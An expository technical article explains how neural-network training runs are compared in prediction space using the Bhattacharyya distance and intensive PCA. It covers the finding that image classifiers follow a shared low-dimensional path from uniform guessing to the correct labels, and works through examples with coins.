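# The shared low-dimensional path of neural network training in prediction space

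## Comparing networks by their predictions

Prediction space lets researchers compare neural networks by their outputs, regardless of their internal construction. Each point is the full list of class probabilities that a network gives on a fixed set of examples. Training changes those probabilities step by step, so a training run traces a path through the space. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared about 150,000 such points from image classifiers of several architectures and sizes, trained with different methods. They reported that the runs move from uniform guessing to the data set's labels through nearly the same small part of the space, which a few coordinates describe fairly well. The final version appeared in *PNAS* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2024).

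The finding bears on an old puzzle about why training deep networks is routine in practice when it should, in theory, be prohibitively hard. Training has to set millions of weights at once, and downhill steps on its objective are not guaranteed to reach the lowest point. Mao and colleagues suggest that if the runs stay within a few dimensions, the problem may be much smaller than the number of weights implies. The strength of that suggestion depends on what "the same" and "low-dimensional" mean, and both depend on how one measures the distance between two networks.

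### Weights and outputs

A classifier takes an input, here a small colour picture, and returns one probability for each of C possible classes. The probabilities add up to one. A neural network computes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in those layers are the weights. The architecture is what each layer computes and how the layers connect.

Training starts with random weights and a training set of correctly labeled examples. The cross-entropy loss is the average, over these examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is zero only when the network gives every correct class probability 1. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, each update uses a small batch of examples,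 and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment during training. A separate test set, which is not used to update the weights, is used to check how the network does on new examples.

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, such as airplane, cat and truck. It has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures.

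Comparing weights cannot show whether two networks learned CIFAR-10 in the same way if their architectures differ. Among the networks that Mao and colleagues trained, a small residual network (a design with shortcuts between layers) has 0.3 million weights, a large residual network has 43.9 million, and a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another, has 9.5 million. Lists of different lengths cannot be subtracted from one another. Padding the shorter list with zeros would not help, because a weight in a filter that slides across the picture has no counterpart in a transformer.

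Comparing the weights of two networks is hardly easier when they have the same architecture. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, reorders many of the weights but leaves the outputs unchanged. Weight space (the space in which each point is the full list of a network's parameters) therefore contains many distant points that represent the same classifier. Mao and colleagues checked whether runs that differ only in their random starting weights share a simple structure in this space. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads most, and found that a few directions could not account for the weights. The share of the variation that the top few directions explained fell proportionally as the number of different starts grew.

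Other researchers have found low-dimensional structure in weight space within a single run. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) cites the prediction-space result alongside work on weights and gradients as support for the general view that training has an effectively low-dimensional structure. Mao and colleagues treat the weight-space and prediction-space findings as separate. This is reasonable because evidence about one space shows little about the other. Weights that lie on a flat sheet can produce predictions that turn through many directions, because the map from weights to predictions is nonlinear. Networks can also make the same predictions with weights that are far apart, as the example of swapped hidden units shows.

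### A whole network as one point

The outputs have the same format for every classifier of the same pictures. Each network, whatever its design, returns ten probabilities per CIFAR-10 picture. Write $p_w^n(c)$ for the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to class $c$ on example $n$, and let $\vec y = (y_1, \dots, y_N)$ be any way of assigning a label to each of the N examples. The network then gives the whole assignment the probability

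$$P_w(\vec y) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p_w^n(y_n).$$

The product is valid because, once the weights and the pictures are given, a trained network's output on one picture does not affect its output on another. In the main text, Mao and colleagues introduce the formula for samples drawn independently from one source, but their appendix derives it with the pictures fixed, assuming only that the predictions are independent given the weights.

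There are $10^{50{,}000}$ ways to label 50,000 pictures with ten classes, and an arbitrary probability distribution over these labelings would need a separate number for nearly every one. The product form needs far fewer numbers because it has only C probabilities for each example. These add up to one, so C − 1 of them are free, and the space has N(C − 1) dimensions. For the CIFAR-10 training set, this is 50,000 × 9 = 450,000.

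The prediction space depends on the images used. For the CIFAR-10 test set, the same calculation gives 10,000 × 9 = 90,000 dimensions. A checkpoint therefore has one position in the training-set space and another in the test-set space, and the distance between them has no direct meaning.

Mao and colleagues use two points for orientation. Ignorance, $P_0$, gives every class probability 1/C on every example. Truth, $P_*$, gives the data set's label probability 1 on every example, including any that the annotators labelled wrongly. Ignorance is the centre of the space, and truth is one of $10^{50{,}000}$ corners. Each corner is a complete labelling of the data set, with probability 1 on every label.

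A new network with the usual random weights starts close to ignorance, and a network that trains well on CIFAR-10 ends close to truth. Agreement between networks at the two ends of training is therefore unsurprising, but their paths in between could differ greatly. A network could fit the airplanes before the cats, or fit the 50,000 training images one at a time in any of 50,000! orders, and each order would give a different trajectory between the same two ends.

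### Measuring distance

To say that two trajectories are close, one needs a distance between two lists of probabilities. Take a single example first. If one network gives the classes probabilities $p(c)$ and another gives them $q(c)$, their overlap is the sum over classes of $\sqrt{p(c)\,q(c)}$. It equals 1 when the two lists agree exactly and 0 when no class has positive probability in both. The Bhattacharyya distance is minus the logarithm of the overlap, averaged over the examples:

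$$d_B(P_u, P_v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}.$$

The definition uses the joint distributions and sums $\sqrt{P_u(\vec y)\,P_v(\vec y)}$ over all $C^N$ labellings. Each term is a product with one factor per example, so the sum splits into a product of N sums, each over C classes. The logarithm then turns this product into an average. Comparing two CIFAR-10 checkpoints therefore takes half a million square roots, with no need to sum over every labelling.

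The distance from ignorance to truth is a useful reference for judging other distances. For each picture, the correct class has probability 1/10 under ignorance and 1 under truth, and the other nine classes have probability 0 under truth. The overlap is therefore $\sqrt{1/10} \approx 0.316$, and its negative logarithm is half of ln 10, or about 1.15. This value is the same for every picture, so the average is also about 1.15.

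Ignorance has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, about 2.30, which is exactly twice its distance to truth. The same factor of two holds for every network. Truth puts all its probability on the correct class, so a network's overlap with truth is the square root of the probability the network gives to that class. Taking the logarithm turns the square root into a factor of one half. Distance to truth is therefore half the loss, and plotting it would add nothing to an ordinary training curve.

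The distance between two networks captures differences that their losses do not. For example, given a picture of a cat, one network might predict cat 50% and dog 50%, while another predicts cat 50% and truck 50%. They have the same loss on this picture and are equally far from the truth, at half of ln 2, or about 0.35. But their overlap with each other is 0.5, so they are ln 2, or about 0.69, apart. Comparing loss curves would miss this difference. When trajectories are close in this distance, the networks spread probability similarly over the wrong answers as well as the right one, picture by picture.

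Unlike ordinary distances, the Bhattacharyya distance does not obey the triangle inequality, so a detour can be shorter than the direct route. Two corners of prediction space that disagree on even one picture have zero overlap there, so they are infinitely far apart, yet each is only 1.15 from ignorance, at the centre of the space. Real networks are never infinitely far apart, because their last layer produces small probabilities rather than exact zeros, but their distances can still violate the triangle inequality. Intensive PCA (InPCA), the method that turns these distances into coordinates, has to allow for this.

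### Why the familiar distance fails

The Hellinger distance is an alternative that uses the same overlap, but it satisfies the triangle inequality and needs no logarithm. In the form that Mao and colleagues consider, it is 2 × (1 − overlap), where the overlap between the joint distributions is the product of the overlaps on all the examples. With 50,000 examples, this product is close to zero unless the two networks make nearly identical predictions, so the distance is close to 2 whether the networks differ a little or a lot.

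If one of two nearly identical networks gives cat 90% and dog 10% on a picture, the other might give 87% and 13%. With differences of similar size on the other pictures, their overlap on each picture is about 0.999. Over 50,000 pictures, these overlaps multiply to about 2 × 10⁻²², so the Hellinger distance is so close to 2 that a computer with sixteen-digit arithmetic would round it to 2. Two networks with an overlap of 0.99 per picture would also be at distance 2, as would two networks with almost nothing in common. The distance has saturated, and nearly every pair of points looks equally far apart. The Bhattacharyya distance is 0.001 for an overlap of 0.999 and 0.010 for an overlap of 0.99, so it preserves the tenfold difference.

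Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018) had already encountered the problem in physics, in *Visualizing probabilistic models*. They studied the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, and plotted its probability distributions under different magnetic fields and coupling strengths as points. As the grid grew from 2 × 2 to 4 × 4, the points spread around a sphere until they were close to equidistant. Drawing several independent copies of the small grid had the same effect, because more data make any two distributions easier to tell apart.

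They solved this by decreasing the number of copies instead of increasing it. If one copy has overlap $b$, then $r$ copies have overlap $b^r$, and in their units the squared Hellinger distance per copy is $8(1 - b^r)/r$. As $r$ approaches zero, this tends to $-8\log b$, a multiple of the Bhattacharyya distance. Taking $r$ to zero is a formal device from the theory of disordered magnets, and it is useful here because the resulting distance reflects how much two distributions differ per unit of data. If two networks differ as much on a second batch of the same size as on the first, adding that batch doubles the total logarithm, and dividing by the number of examples, $N$, leaves the distance unchanged.

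Taking the logarithm is one way to avoid the problem caused by multiplying over examples. Another is to compute an angle or a difference for each example separately and then average. Mao and colleagues use such an average for the geodesic, described below. They also discuss a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of difference between distributions, but it puts truth infinitely far from everything else and so stretches the last part of every training run.

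### The shortest path, and progress along it

A geodesic is a shortest path, and the one between ignorance and truth is easier to find if we treat probabilities as points on a sphere. The square roots of the ten probabilities for one image give the coordinates of a point. The squares of these coordinates add up to one, so the point lies on a sphere of radius 1. Every possible prediction for the image corresponds to a point on one section of that sphere.

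The square root makes small distances reflect how easily someone could tell two nearby distributions apart from samples, which statisticians measure with the Fisher information metric. Raising a probability from 50% to 51% is hard to detect, while raising it from 0.1% to 1.1% makes a rare event eleven times as common. The plain difference is 0.01 in both cases, but the square root changes by 0.007 in the first and 0.073 in the second. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) explains that the square root is used because, with a factor of two, straight-line distances between neighbouring points match the Fisher metric.

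The shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc of a great circle. In prediction space there is one sphere per picture, and the geodesic follows all 50,000 arcs at once, at the same relative pace. With $d$ for the angle between the two ends on one sphere and α for the fraction of the way travelled, the point on the arc is

$$\sqrt{p^{\alpha}} = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)d)}{\sin d}\,\sqrt{p_0} + \frac{\sin(\alpha d)}{\sin d}\,\sqrt{p_*}.$$

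For ten classes, the angle between ignorance and truth is about 72 degrees. Halfway along the geodesic, the correct class has a probability of about 66% and each of the other nine has 3.8%, on every picture. One hundredth of the way along, the correct class has 10.8% and each of the others has 9.9%. That lead is enough to classify all 50,000 pictures correctly, so every point on the geodesic after ignorance has zero training error. A real network gets some pictures right long before others, so its trajectory must leave the geodesic.

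Mao and colleagues use the geodesic as a ruler. For any checkpoint they look for the closest point on it, measuring closeness by the angle on each picture's sphere, averaged over the pictures. The fraction α of that closest point is the checkpoint's progress:

$$s_w = \underset{\alpha \in [0,1]}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos^{-1} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sqrt{p_w^n(c)\,p_{0,*}^{n,\alpha}(c)}.$$

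Here $p_{0,*}^{n,\alpha}(c)$ is the probability of class $c$ on example $n$ at fraction α along the geodesic. Progress is 0 at ignorance and 1 at truth. Treating the joint distribution as one point on a single huge sphere, instead of averaging over separate spheres, would bring back saturation, and a trajectory would appear to jump abruptly from ignorance to truth.

Progress is different from accuracy. With ten classes, a network that classifies every image with total certainty but gets 60% of them wrong still has progress 1, because the truth is the nearest point to it on the geodesic. Mao and colleagues show that this holds for any fully certain network whose error rate is below $1 - 1/\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is the number of classes; for ten classes, this is about 68%. Conversely, the point on the geodesic at progress 0.01 has perfect accuracy. Networks do not behave like either extreme during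 ordinary training, and in the experiments progress and training error moved closely together.

Comparing runs at the same values of progress, such as 0.3 and 0.4, instead of at the same epoch removes differences in speed. Suppose two runs pass through exactly the same points, but one gets as far in 10 updates as the other does in 20. They would look different in an update-by-update comparison even though their paths are identical. Comparing by epoch has the same problem because the number of updates in an epoch depends on the batch size. On CIFAR-10, an epoch contains 250 updates with batches of 200 images and 50 with batches of 1,000. Different architectures also advance by different amounts per update.

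Training records consist of separate checkpoints, so Mao and colleagues fill the gaps with short geodesics between one checkpoint and the next. This turns each run into a continuous curve $P_{u(s)}$ with a point for every level of progress $s$. The distance between two trajectories is then the average Bhattacharyya distance at equal progress:

$$d_{\text{traj}}(\tau_u, \tau_v) = \int_0^1 d_B\big(P_{u(s)}, P_{v(s)}\big)\,ds.$$

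A value of zero would mean that the two runs visit the same predictions in the same order, though they may take different amounts of time, which the measure deliberately ignores. The value depends on all of $s$ from 0 to 1, including the stretch near ignorance. Runs with ordinary starting weights resemble each other there anyway, so the middle of the range is a harder test of whether they follow the same path.

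### Sloppy models and the claim about training

The idea that such a large space might contain such a thin set of trajectories came from physics. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues review models with many adjustable parameters, from cell signalling to the cosmic microwave background, and describe a recurring pattern called sloppiness: the predictions respond strongly to a few combinations of parameters and barely at all to the rest. The eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix measure how far the predictions move when a given combination changes. In a sloppy model, they spread over many powers of ten, at roughly even spacing on a logarithmic scale. For models with about ten parameters, the largest is commonly more than a million times the smallest, according to *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024), a case study of power systems. There is no agreed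 cutoff, though *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) counts a ratio of about a thousand as enough. The set of all predictions that a sloppy model can make has a matching shape, long in one direction and narrower in each successive direction by a roughly constant factor. Physicists call this shape a hyper-ribbon, since an ordinary ribbon is much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick. The widths are a more reliable sign of sloppiness than the eigenvalues, which change when a parameter is merely rescaled, as *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) points out.

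Quinn, Clement and colleagues included a small neural network for handwritten digits among their examples in 2018, but each point in their pictures was one test image. The points formed a shapeless cloud at the start of training and ten clusters, one per digit, by the end. The 2021 review then described work with Pratik Chaudhari, a machine-learning researcher, in which a network's outputs on a whole set of images would together represent the network. Mao and colleagues, who include Chaudhari and two of the review's authors, Mark Transtrum and James Sethna, adopted this construction.

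In physics, the hyper-ribbon is the set of all predictions a model can make across all permitted values of its parameters. Mao and colleagues do not expect that set to be low-dimensional for a deep network. They trained networks to fit randomly assigned labels on CIFAR-10, which takes the networks towards corners of prediction space far from the correct labels. Their claim is instead that the training manifold, the much smaller set of points that training runs visit, is low-dimensional. A low dimension there would reflect the training, the data and the starting point, and would not limit what the networks could represent. They use "manifold" loosely, for a region that a few coordinates reproduce well but not exactly. For the CIFAR-10 training set, the first three InPCA coordinates reproduced 76% of the structure of the distances, as measured by explained stress.

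According to the article's abstract, networks of many kinds "lie on the same manifold", but networks with different architectures "follow distinguishable trajectories". Both can be true because networks can take different paths through the same low-dimensional set, just as ten people can cross a flat field by separate routes while two coordinates still describe all their positions. Networks could also all follow the same path without that path being low-dimensional, since a curve that turns in a new direction at every step needs as many coordinates as it has steps. To test whether networks share a low-dimensional set, one pools the checkpoints from all the runs and counts how many coordinates are needed to reproduce the distances between them. Testing for a shared path requires comparing pairs of runs at equal progress, and changing the optimiser can give a different result from changing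 the architecture.

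## How intensive PCA turns distances into coordinates

Intensive PCA (InPCA) gives each checkpoint a position using only the distances between checkpoints. We need these positions to count how many coordinates a pool of checkpoints requires. For $m$ checkpoints, the distances form an $m \times m$ table $D$, with a Bhattacharyya distance in each cell. Quinn, Clement and colleagues built InPCA by extending two older methods, and most of its steps come from them.

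Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular axes for a cloud of points and orders them by how much the points vary along each one. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains that, among all linear projections to a given number of dimensions, PCA keeps the most variance and has the smallest reconstruction error.

PCA normally starts from the coordinates of the points. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) finds the same axes from the distances alone. The squared distance between points $x_i$ and $x_j$ is $|x_i|^2 + |x_j|^2 - 2\,x_i\cdot x_j$. From each cell in the table of squared distances, MDS subtracts the average of its row and the average of its column, adds back the average of the whole table, and multiplies the result by −1/2. This removes the length terms and leaves the inner product $x_i\cdot x_j$, with both points measured from the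 mean of all the points. The eigenvectors of this new table, scaled by the square roots of its eigenvalues, are the coordinates that PCA would give. The size of the table depends on the number of points and not on the number of dimensions, which helps when the space has 450,000 dimensions.

### From many copies to none

The obvious way to apply PCA to networks is to use the square roots of their joint probabilities as coordinates. The straight-line distance between two networks is then the Hellinger distance, which gets close to its maximum when there are many examples. If all $m$ networks are equally far apart, they form the corners of a higher-dimensional tetrahedron, which Quinn, Abbott and colleagues point out needs at least $m-1$ dimensions in ordinary space. PCA then gives $m-1$ equal eigenvalues, so with 1,000 networks the first three axes would account for 3/999 of the spread, or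 0.3%, however similar the networks' training had been.

*Visualizing probabilistic models in Minkowski space with intensive symmetrized Kullback-Leibler embedding* (Teoh, Quinn and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty for a continuous path. When a bell curve of fixed width slides along a line, the length of its path through the space of distributions is the distance it slides divided by its width, so the path can be arbitrarily long. But the square roots keep every distribution on a sphere of fixed radius, so a long path has to keep curving into new dimensions to fit, and a plot of only the first two or three would show a tangle.

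Quinn, Clement and colleagues arrived at the Bhattacharyya distance by considering $r$ independent copies of a system and letting $r$ go to zero. To get InPCA, they carried the whole PCA calculation through the same limit. If $b_{ij}$ is the overlap of distributions $i$ and $j$ for one copy, the inner product for $r$ copies is $4b_{ij}^{\,r}$ in their units. For small $r$, the inner product per copy is

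$$\frac{4\,b_{ij}^{\,r}}{r} \approx \frac{4}{r} + 4\log b_{ij}.$$

The term $4/r$ grows without limit as $r$ shrinks, but it is the same in every cell, so centring the table removes it and leaves the centred table of $4\log b_{ij}$. This is the same as running MDS with $-8\log b_{ij}$ in place of the squared distances. Mao and colleagues drop the factor of 8 and divide by the number of examples, which rescales the picture without changing its shape. "Intensive" is a physics term for a quantity, such as temperature, that does not grow with the size of the system.

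Quinn, Clement and colleagues tested the limit of zero copies on the 2 × 2 Ising model, which has two parameters. The points all crowded into one corner of the plot when the number of copies was very large, but spread out into a two-dimensional sheet as it went to zero. For models that predict numbers with Gaussian noise, $-8\log b_{ij}$ is the squared difference between the predictions in units of the noise, and InPCA gives the same result as ordinary PCA.

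The centred table can have negative eigenvalues in the limit as the number of copies $r$ goes to zero. This is impossible for a whole number of copies, because the table is then a matrix multiplied by its own transpose.

### The algorithm

As Mao and colleagues apply it to networks, the procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the distance $D_{uv} = d_B(P_u, P_v)$ for every pair of checkpoints.
2. Centre the table: $W = -\tfrac{1}{2}LDL$, where $L_{uv} = \delta_{uv} - 1/m$. Here $\delta_{uv}$ is 1 if $u = v$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $L$ on both sides is the subtraction of averages described above.
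3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and eigenvectors of $W$. Call the matrix of eigenvectors $U$.
4. Sort the eigenvalues by absolute size, ignoring their signs.
5. Give checkpoint $u$ the coordinates $X_{uk} = \sqrt{|\lambda_k|}\,U_{uk}$.

A coordinate with a positive eigenvalue adds to the squared distance between two points, as in ordinary geometry, while one with a negative eigenvalue subtracts from it. Physicists call these space-like and time-like coordinates, after the Minkowski geometry of special relativity, where the separation between two events is the squared distance in space minus the squared distance in time. Step 4 sorts by absolute size because a large negative eigenvalue affects the distances as much as a large positive one, and sorting by signed value would put it last.

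With all the coordinates in use, the positions reproduce every distance exactly:

$$\sum_k \operatorname{sign}(\lambda_k)\,(X_{uk} - X_{vk})^2 = D_{uv}.$$

This holds because expanding the square turns the left side into $W_{uu} + W_{vv} - 2W_{uv}$, where the averages subtracted in step 2 cancel and leave $D_{uv}$. Mao and colleagues prove this for any symmetric table of distances with zeros on its diagonal. Such a table filled with random numbers would also embed exactly, so an exact embedding isn't evidence about neural networks. The random table might need all $m-1$ coordinates, however, so the informative part of the result is how quickly the eigenvalues shrink.

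InPCA treats the Bhattacharyya distance as a *squared* length. A negative eigenvalue appears only when no arrangement of points in ordinary space has the required squared lengths. Breaking the triangle inequality is not enough to produce one, because squared lengths can break it even in ordinary space. For example, three points spaced one unit apart on a line have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, and 4 is more than 1 + 1.

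### Three coins

Three coins with chances of heads of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 are enough to show this. The overlap of the first two is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.5}+\sqrt{0.1\times0.5} = 0.8944$, so their distance is 0.1116. By symmetry, the fair coin is equally far from the third. The two biased coins have an overlap of 0.6 and a distance of 0.5108. In the order 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, the table and its centred version are

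$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1116 & 0.5108\\ 0.1116 & 0 & 0.1116\\ 0.5108 & 0.1116 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1259 & 0.0036 & -0.1295\\ 0.0036 & -0.0072 & 0.0036\\ -0.1295 & 0.0036 & 0.1259\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each diagonal cell of $W$ is one point's squared distance from the centre of the cloud. The fair coin's squared distance is negative, which is impossible in ordinary space.

The eigenvalues of $W$ are 0.2554, −0.0108 and 0. The zero is always there, because centring makes each row sum to zero. The eigenvector for 0.2554 is $(1, 0, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the one for −0.0108 is $(1, -2, 1)/\sqrt{6}$. Multiplying each by the square root of the absolute eigenvalue gives the positions:

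| Chance of heads | Space-like coordinate | Time-like coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3574 | 0.0423 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.0847 |
| 0.1 | −0.3574 | 0.0423 |

The coins at 0.9 and 0.5 differ by 0.3574 in the first coordinate and 0.1270 in the second. Their distance is therefore 0.3574² − 0.1270² = 0.1277 − 0.0161 = 0.1116, which matches the original distance. The two biased coins have the same time-like coordinate, so their distance is the squared difference in the first coordinate, 0.7148² ≈ 0.511.

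An ordinary triangle with these squared lengths would have sides of 0.334, 0.334 and 0.715. No such triangle exists, because the two short sides add up to only 0.668. In general, if $a$ is the squared length between the fair coin and either biased coin, and $c$ is the squared length between the two biased coins, the second eigenvalue is $(4a-c)/6$. It is zero when $c = 4a$, which places the three coins evenly spaced on a straight line, and negative when $c$ is larger.

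The second eigenvalue changes sign as the number of copies, $r$, falls. For one copy of each coin ($r = 1$), the square roots of the probabilities put the coins on an arc of a circle. The second eigenvalue is positive because the curved arc takes up two ordinary dimensions. As $r$ decreases, the arc flattens. At $r \approx 0.7$ the three coins lie on a straight line, and for smaller $r$ the second coordinate is time-like.

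The time-like coordinate becomes more important when the coins are more extreme. For coins with chances of heads of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, the fair coin is 0.256 from each of the other two, which are 1.614 apart, and the eigenvalues are 0.807 and −0.099. Quinn, Clement and colleagues embedded 2,000 coins and found that the first coordinate corresponded to a coin's bias and the second, time-like coordinate to its variance. On their plot, the coins at a given distance from the fair coin lie on a hyperbola, whereas on an ordinary map they would lie on a circle.

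This makes InPCA plots easy to misread. Two points can look far apart and still be at zero distance if their separations along the space-like and time-like axes cancel; physicists call such a separation light-like. In the CIFAR-10 embedding, the second coordinate is time-like, and networks within 0.2 of truth appear more than 4 units away from it in the plot. The squared distance between these networks and truth is negative when computed from the first three coordinates alone, and the remaining coordinates restore its true positive value. For this reason, Mao and colleagues use the plots for illustration and base their analysis on the full table of distances.

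### How much the first few coordinates keep

A plot shows two or three coordinates out of thousands, so one needs a score for what it leaves out. Explained stress compares the centred table $W$ with the version rebuilt from the first $d$ coordinates. It is one minus the size of the error relative to the size of the table, where "size" means the square root of the sum of squared cells. In terms of eigenvalues this is

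$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>d} \lambda_k^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}}.$$

For the three coins and one coordinate, it is 1 − 0.0108/0.2556, or about 96%. For the more extreme coins it is 88%.

The square root makes the score lower than a similar share of variance would be. Mao and colleagues report 76% for three coordinates on CIFAR-10, which means the relative error is 0.24. The omitted eigenvalues therefore account for 0.24², or about 6%, of the sum of squares, so the score would have been about 94% without the root.

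Mao and colleagues also use a second score, explained pairwise distances, which checks the distances themselves:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{ij}\big|D_{ij} - \lVert X_i - X_j\rVert^2\big|}{\sum_{ij} D_{ij}}.$$

Here $X$ has only the first $d$ coordinates, and the squared length counts time-like coordinates negatively, as before. With one coordinate, the distance between the biased coins is exact, and the other two distances each come out as 0.1277 instead of 0.1116. The errors add up to 0.032 and the true distances to 0.734, so this score is also about 96%.

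With thousands of points, the two scores can differ widely. Suppose one eigenvalue is 1 and a hundred others are 0.01 each. One coordinate then has an explained stress of 90%, because the small eigenvalues nearly vanish when squared. But it explains only 50% of the pairwise distances, because the sum of all distances is proportional to the plain sum of the eigenvalues, and the hundred small ones make up half of that. Explained stress can therefore be high when a picture has the broad layout right but loses many small differences. Explained pairwise distances is lower when those differences are lost, and also when distances in the picture are too long, as happens when it leaves out a time-like coordinate.

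If the eigenvalues are all positive and each is a fixed fraction of the one before, as in an ideal hyper-ribbon, the two scores are equal. Real networks depart from this ideal. On the CIFAR-10 test images, Mao and colleagues report that ten coordinates explain 56% of the pairwise distances, while only three give an explained stress of 63%. Much of the difference between networks is therefore spread over directions that plots don't show.

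### Adding a network to an existing picture

Someone who trains a new network need not start again. The new network's distances to the $m$ old ones fix its place, much as distances to known landmarks fix a position on a map. One centres the new row of distances with the averages of the old table to get $W_{wu}$ and then projects it onto the old eigenvectors:

$$X_{wk} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\lambda_k)}{\sqrt{|\lambda_k|}}\sum_{u=1}^{m} W_{wu}\,U_{uk}.$$

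Mao and colleagues print the formula without the sign, which would mirror the new points along the time-like axes.

Suppose we add a fourth coin with a 0.7 chance of heads. Its distances from the coins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 are 0.0336, 0.0213 and 0.2431, and the formula places it at 0.147 on the space-like axis and −0.063 on the time-like axis. This is between the 0.9 coin and the fair coin, as expected. The distances measured from this position are each 0.0003 too short, because four coins generally need three coordinates and we have used only two. The missing direction is at right angles to the plane containing the first three coins, so including it would add the same amount to each distance.

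Mao and colleagues adapted the formula to show training and test predictions in one plot, although the two belong to different spaces. They took the distances between test predictions but centred them with the averages from the training table. They call this method "somewhat peculiar", and it requires equal numbers of training and test points and similar averages in the two sets. Ten coordinates computed from the training predictions explained 52% of the pairwise distances between test predictions, close to the 56% for coordinates computed from the test predictions themselves. Networks therefore differ on new images in largely the same directions as they do on the training images.

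The axes also depend on which points are included. Including some checkpoints several times moves the centre of the cloud towards them and changes the axes, which makes their differences easier to see. Mao and colleagues describe a weighted InPCA that has the same effect without enlarging the table. Adding a new point by the formula above is the special case in which that point has zero weight. Quinn, Clement and colleagues acknowledge that InPCA can only describe the sampled points, and a thinly sampled region will have little influence on the axes.

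### Cost, and using fewer pictures

The table for Mao and colleagues' 151,407 CIFAR-10 checkpoints has about 23 billion cells, or roughly 180 gigabytes at eight bytes per cell. To save memory, they used a feature of the NumPy library that reads large arrays from disk in pieces. Plotting requires only the few eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Explained stress can also be computed without the full set, because the sum of all the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared cells of $W$. Training the networks and analysing the results took about 60,000 GPU hours in total.

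They mention that computing the axes from a subset of the checkpoints and adding the rest by the formula would take less computation, but they did not do this. They did test subsets of the training pictures. They computed the axes from distances based on 5,000, 500 or 50 of the 50,000 pictures, then placed the original distances, based on all the pictures, in these coordinates. With 500 pictures (1% of the data), the plot still looked much like the original, and the share of pairwise distances explained stayed high even with 50.

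The result was less clear for the test pictures, which were studied in subsets of 1,000, 100 and 10 out of 10,000. In their main text, Mao and colleagues describe the explained share as consistently high for both training and test data, but in a supplementary caption they call it low for the test data and note that the shapes are more diffuse.

The embedding should be somewhat robust to using a random sample of the pictures, because the Bhattacharyya distance is an average over pictures and a sample can estimate that average. Small samples add noise to each distance, which should obscure the small eigenvalues well before it affects the large ones. A subset is therefore adequate for showing the overall layout of the trajectories but unreliable for fine distinctions between similar networks. For ImageNet, a larger data set with 1,000 classes, Mao and colleagues also noticed that the embedding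 looked similar after they used a random matrix to compress the 1,000 probabilities into a shorter list.

### Other maps and other distances

Researchers more often plot high-dimensional data with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep each point near its original neighbours. Both methods distort long distances to do so, which is a serious drawback when checking whether two trajectories stay close along their whole length. The user also chooses the number of dimensions, and neither method produces eigenvalues that show how many the data needed.

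Quinn, Clement and colleagues compared InPCA with t-SNE and with diffusion maps, another method that favours local structure. They applied all three, using the same intensive distance, to a six-parameter cosmological model that predicts the cosmic microwave background. The first coordinate from each method followed the strength of density fluctuations in the early universe. The second InPCA coordinate followed the Hubble constant, the expansion rate of the universe, which also has a large effect on the data. The second diffusion-map coordinate followed a different parameter, and t-SNE recovered only the fluctuation strength. Quinn and colleagues also note that t-SNE depends on several settings and a random seed, while InPCA has no settings to tune and always gives the same output for the same input.

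InPCA still requires a choice of distance, but its steps work with any. In *Density estimation with LLMs*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) chose the Hellinger distance because it obeys the triangle inequality. They used it to compare a language model's successive estimates of a probability distribution. Each point was a single distribution over 100 bins, so there was no product over thousands of examples to make the distance saturate. Two coordinates captured about 90% of the variance.

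Teoh and colleagues used the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_x (p(x)-q(x))\log\big(p(x)/q(x)\big)$, and named the resulting method isKL. Its advantage is clearest for coins, where two coordinates reproduce the distances between all possible coins exactly. For chances of heads $p$ and $q$, the divergence is the difference in chances multiplied by the difference in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Any product can be written as a difference of two squares, $uv = \big(\tfrac{u+v}{2}\big)^2 - \big(\tfrac{u-v}{2}\big)^2$, so the two coordinates are a space-like one, $(\eta+p)/2$, and a time-like one, $(\eta-p)/2$, where $\eta$ is the log-odds. For example, coins at 0.9 and 0.5 differ by 1.299 in the first and 0.899 in the second, and the difference of the squares is 0.879, which is their divergence.

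The same algebra works for every exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Ising model. Each parameter contributes one space-like and one time-like coordinate, and there are no others. One can also calculate the coordinates directly from averages. For the Ising model, these are the magnetisation and the energy, which a simulation can estimate on a grid of any reasonable size. Calculating the Bhattacharyya distance instead requires the probability of every arrangement of the magnets, which is feasible only for tiny grids.

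Many sets of coordinates, some more stretched than others, give the same distances, because multiplying $\eta$ by a constant and dividing $p$ by the same constant leaves their product unchanged. Teoh and colleagues choose the constant that minimizes the sum of the squared coordinates.

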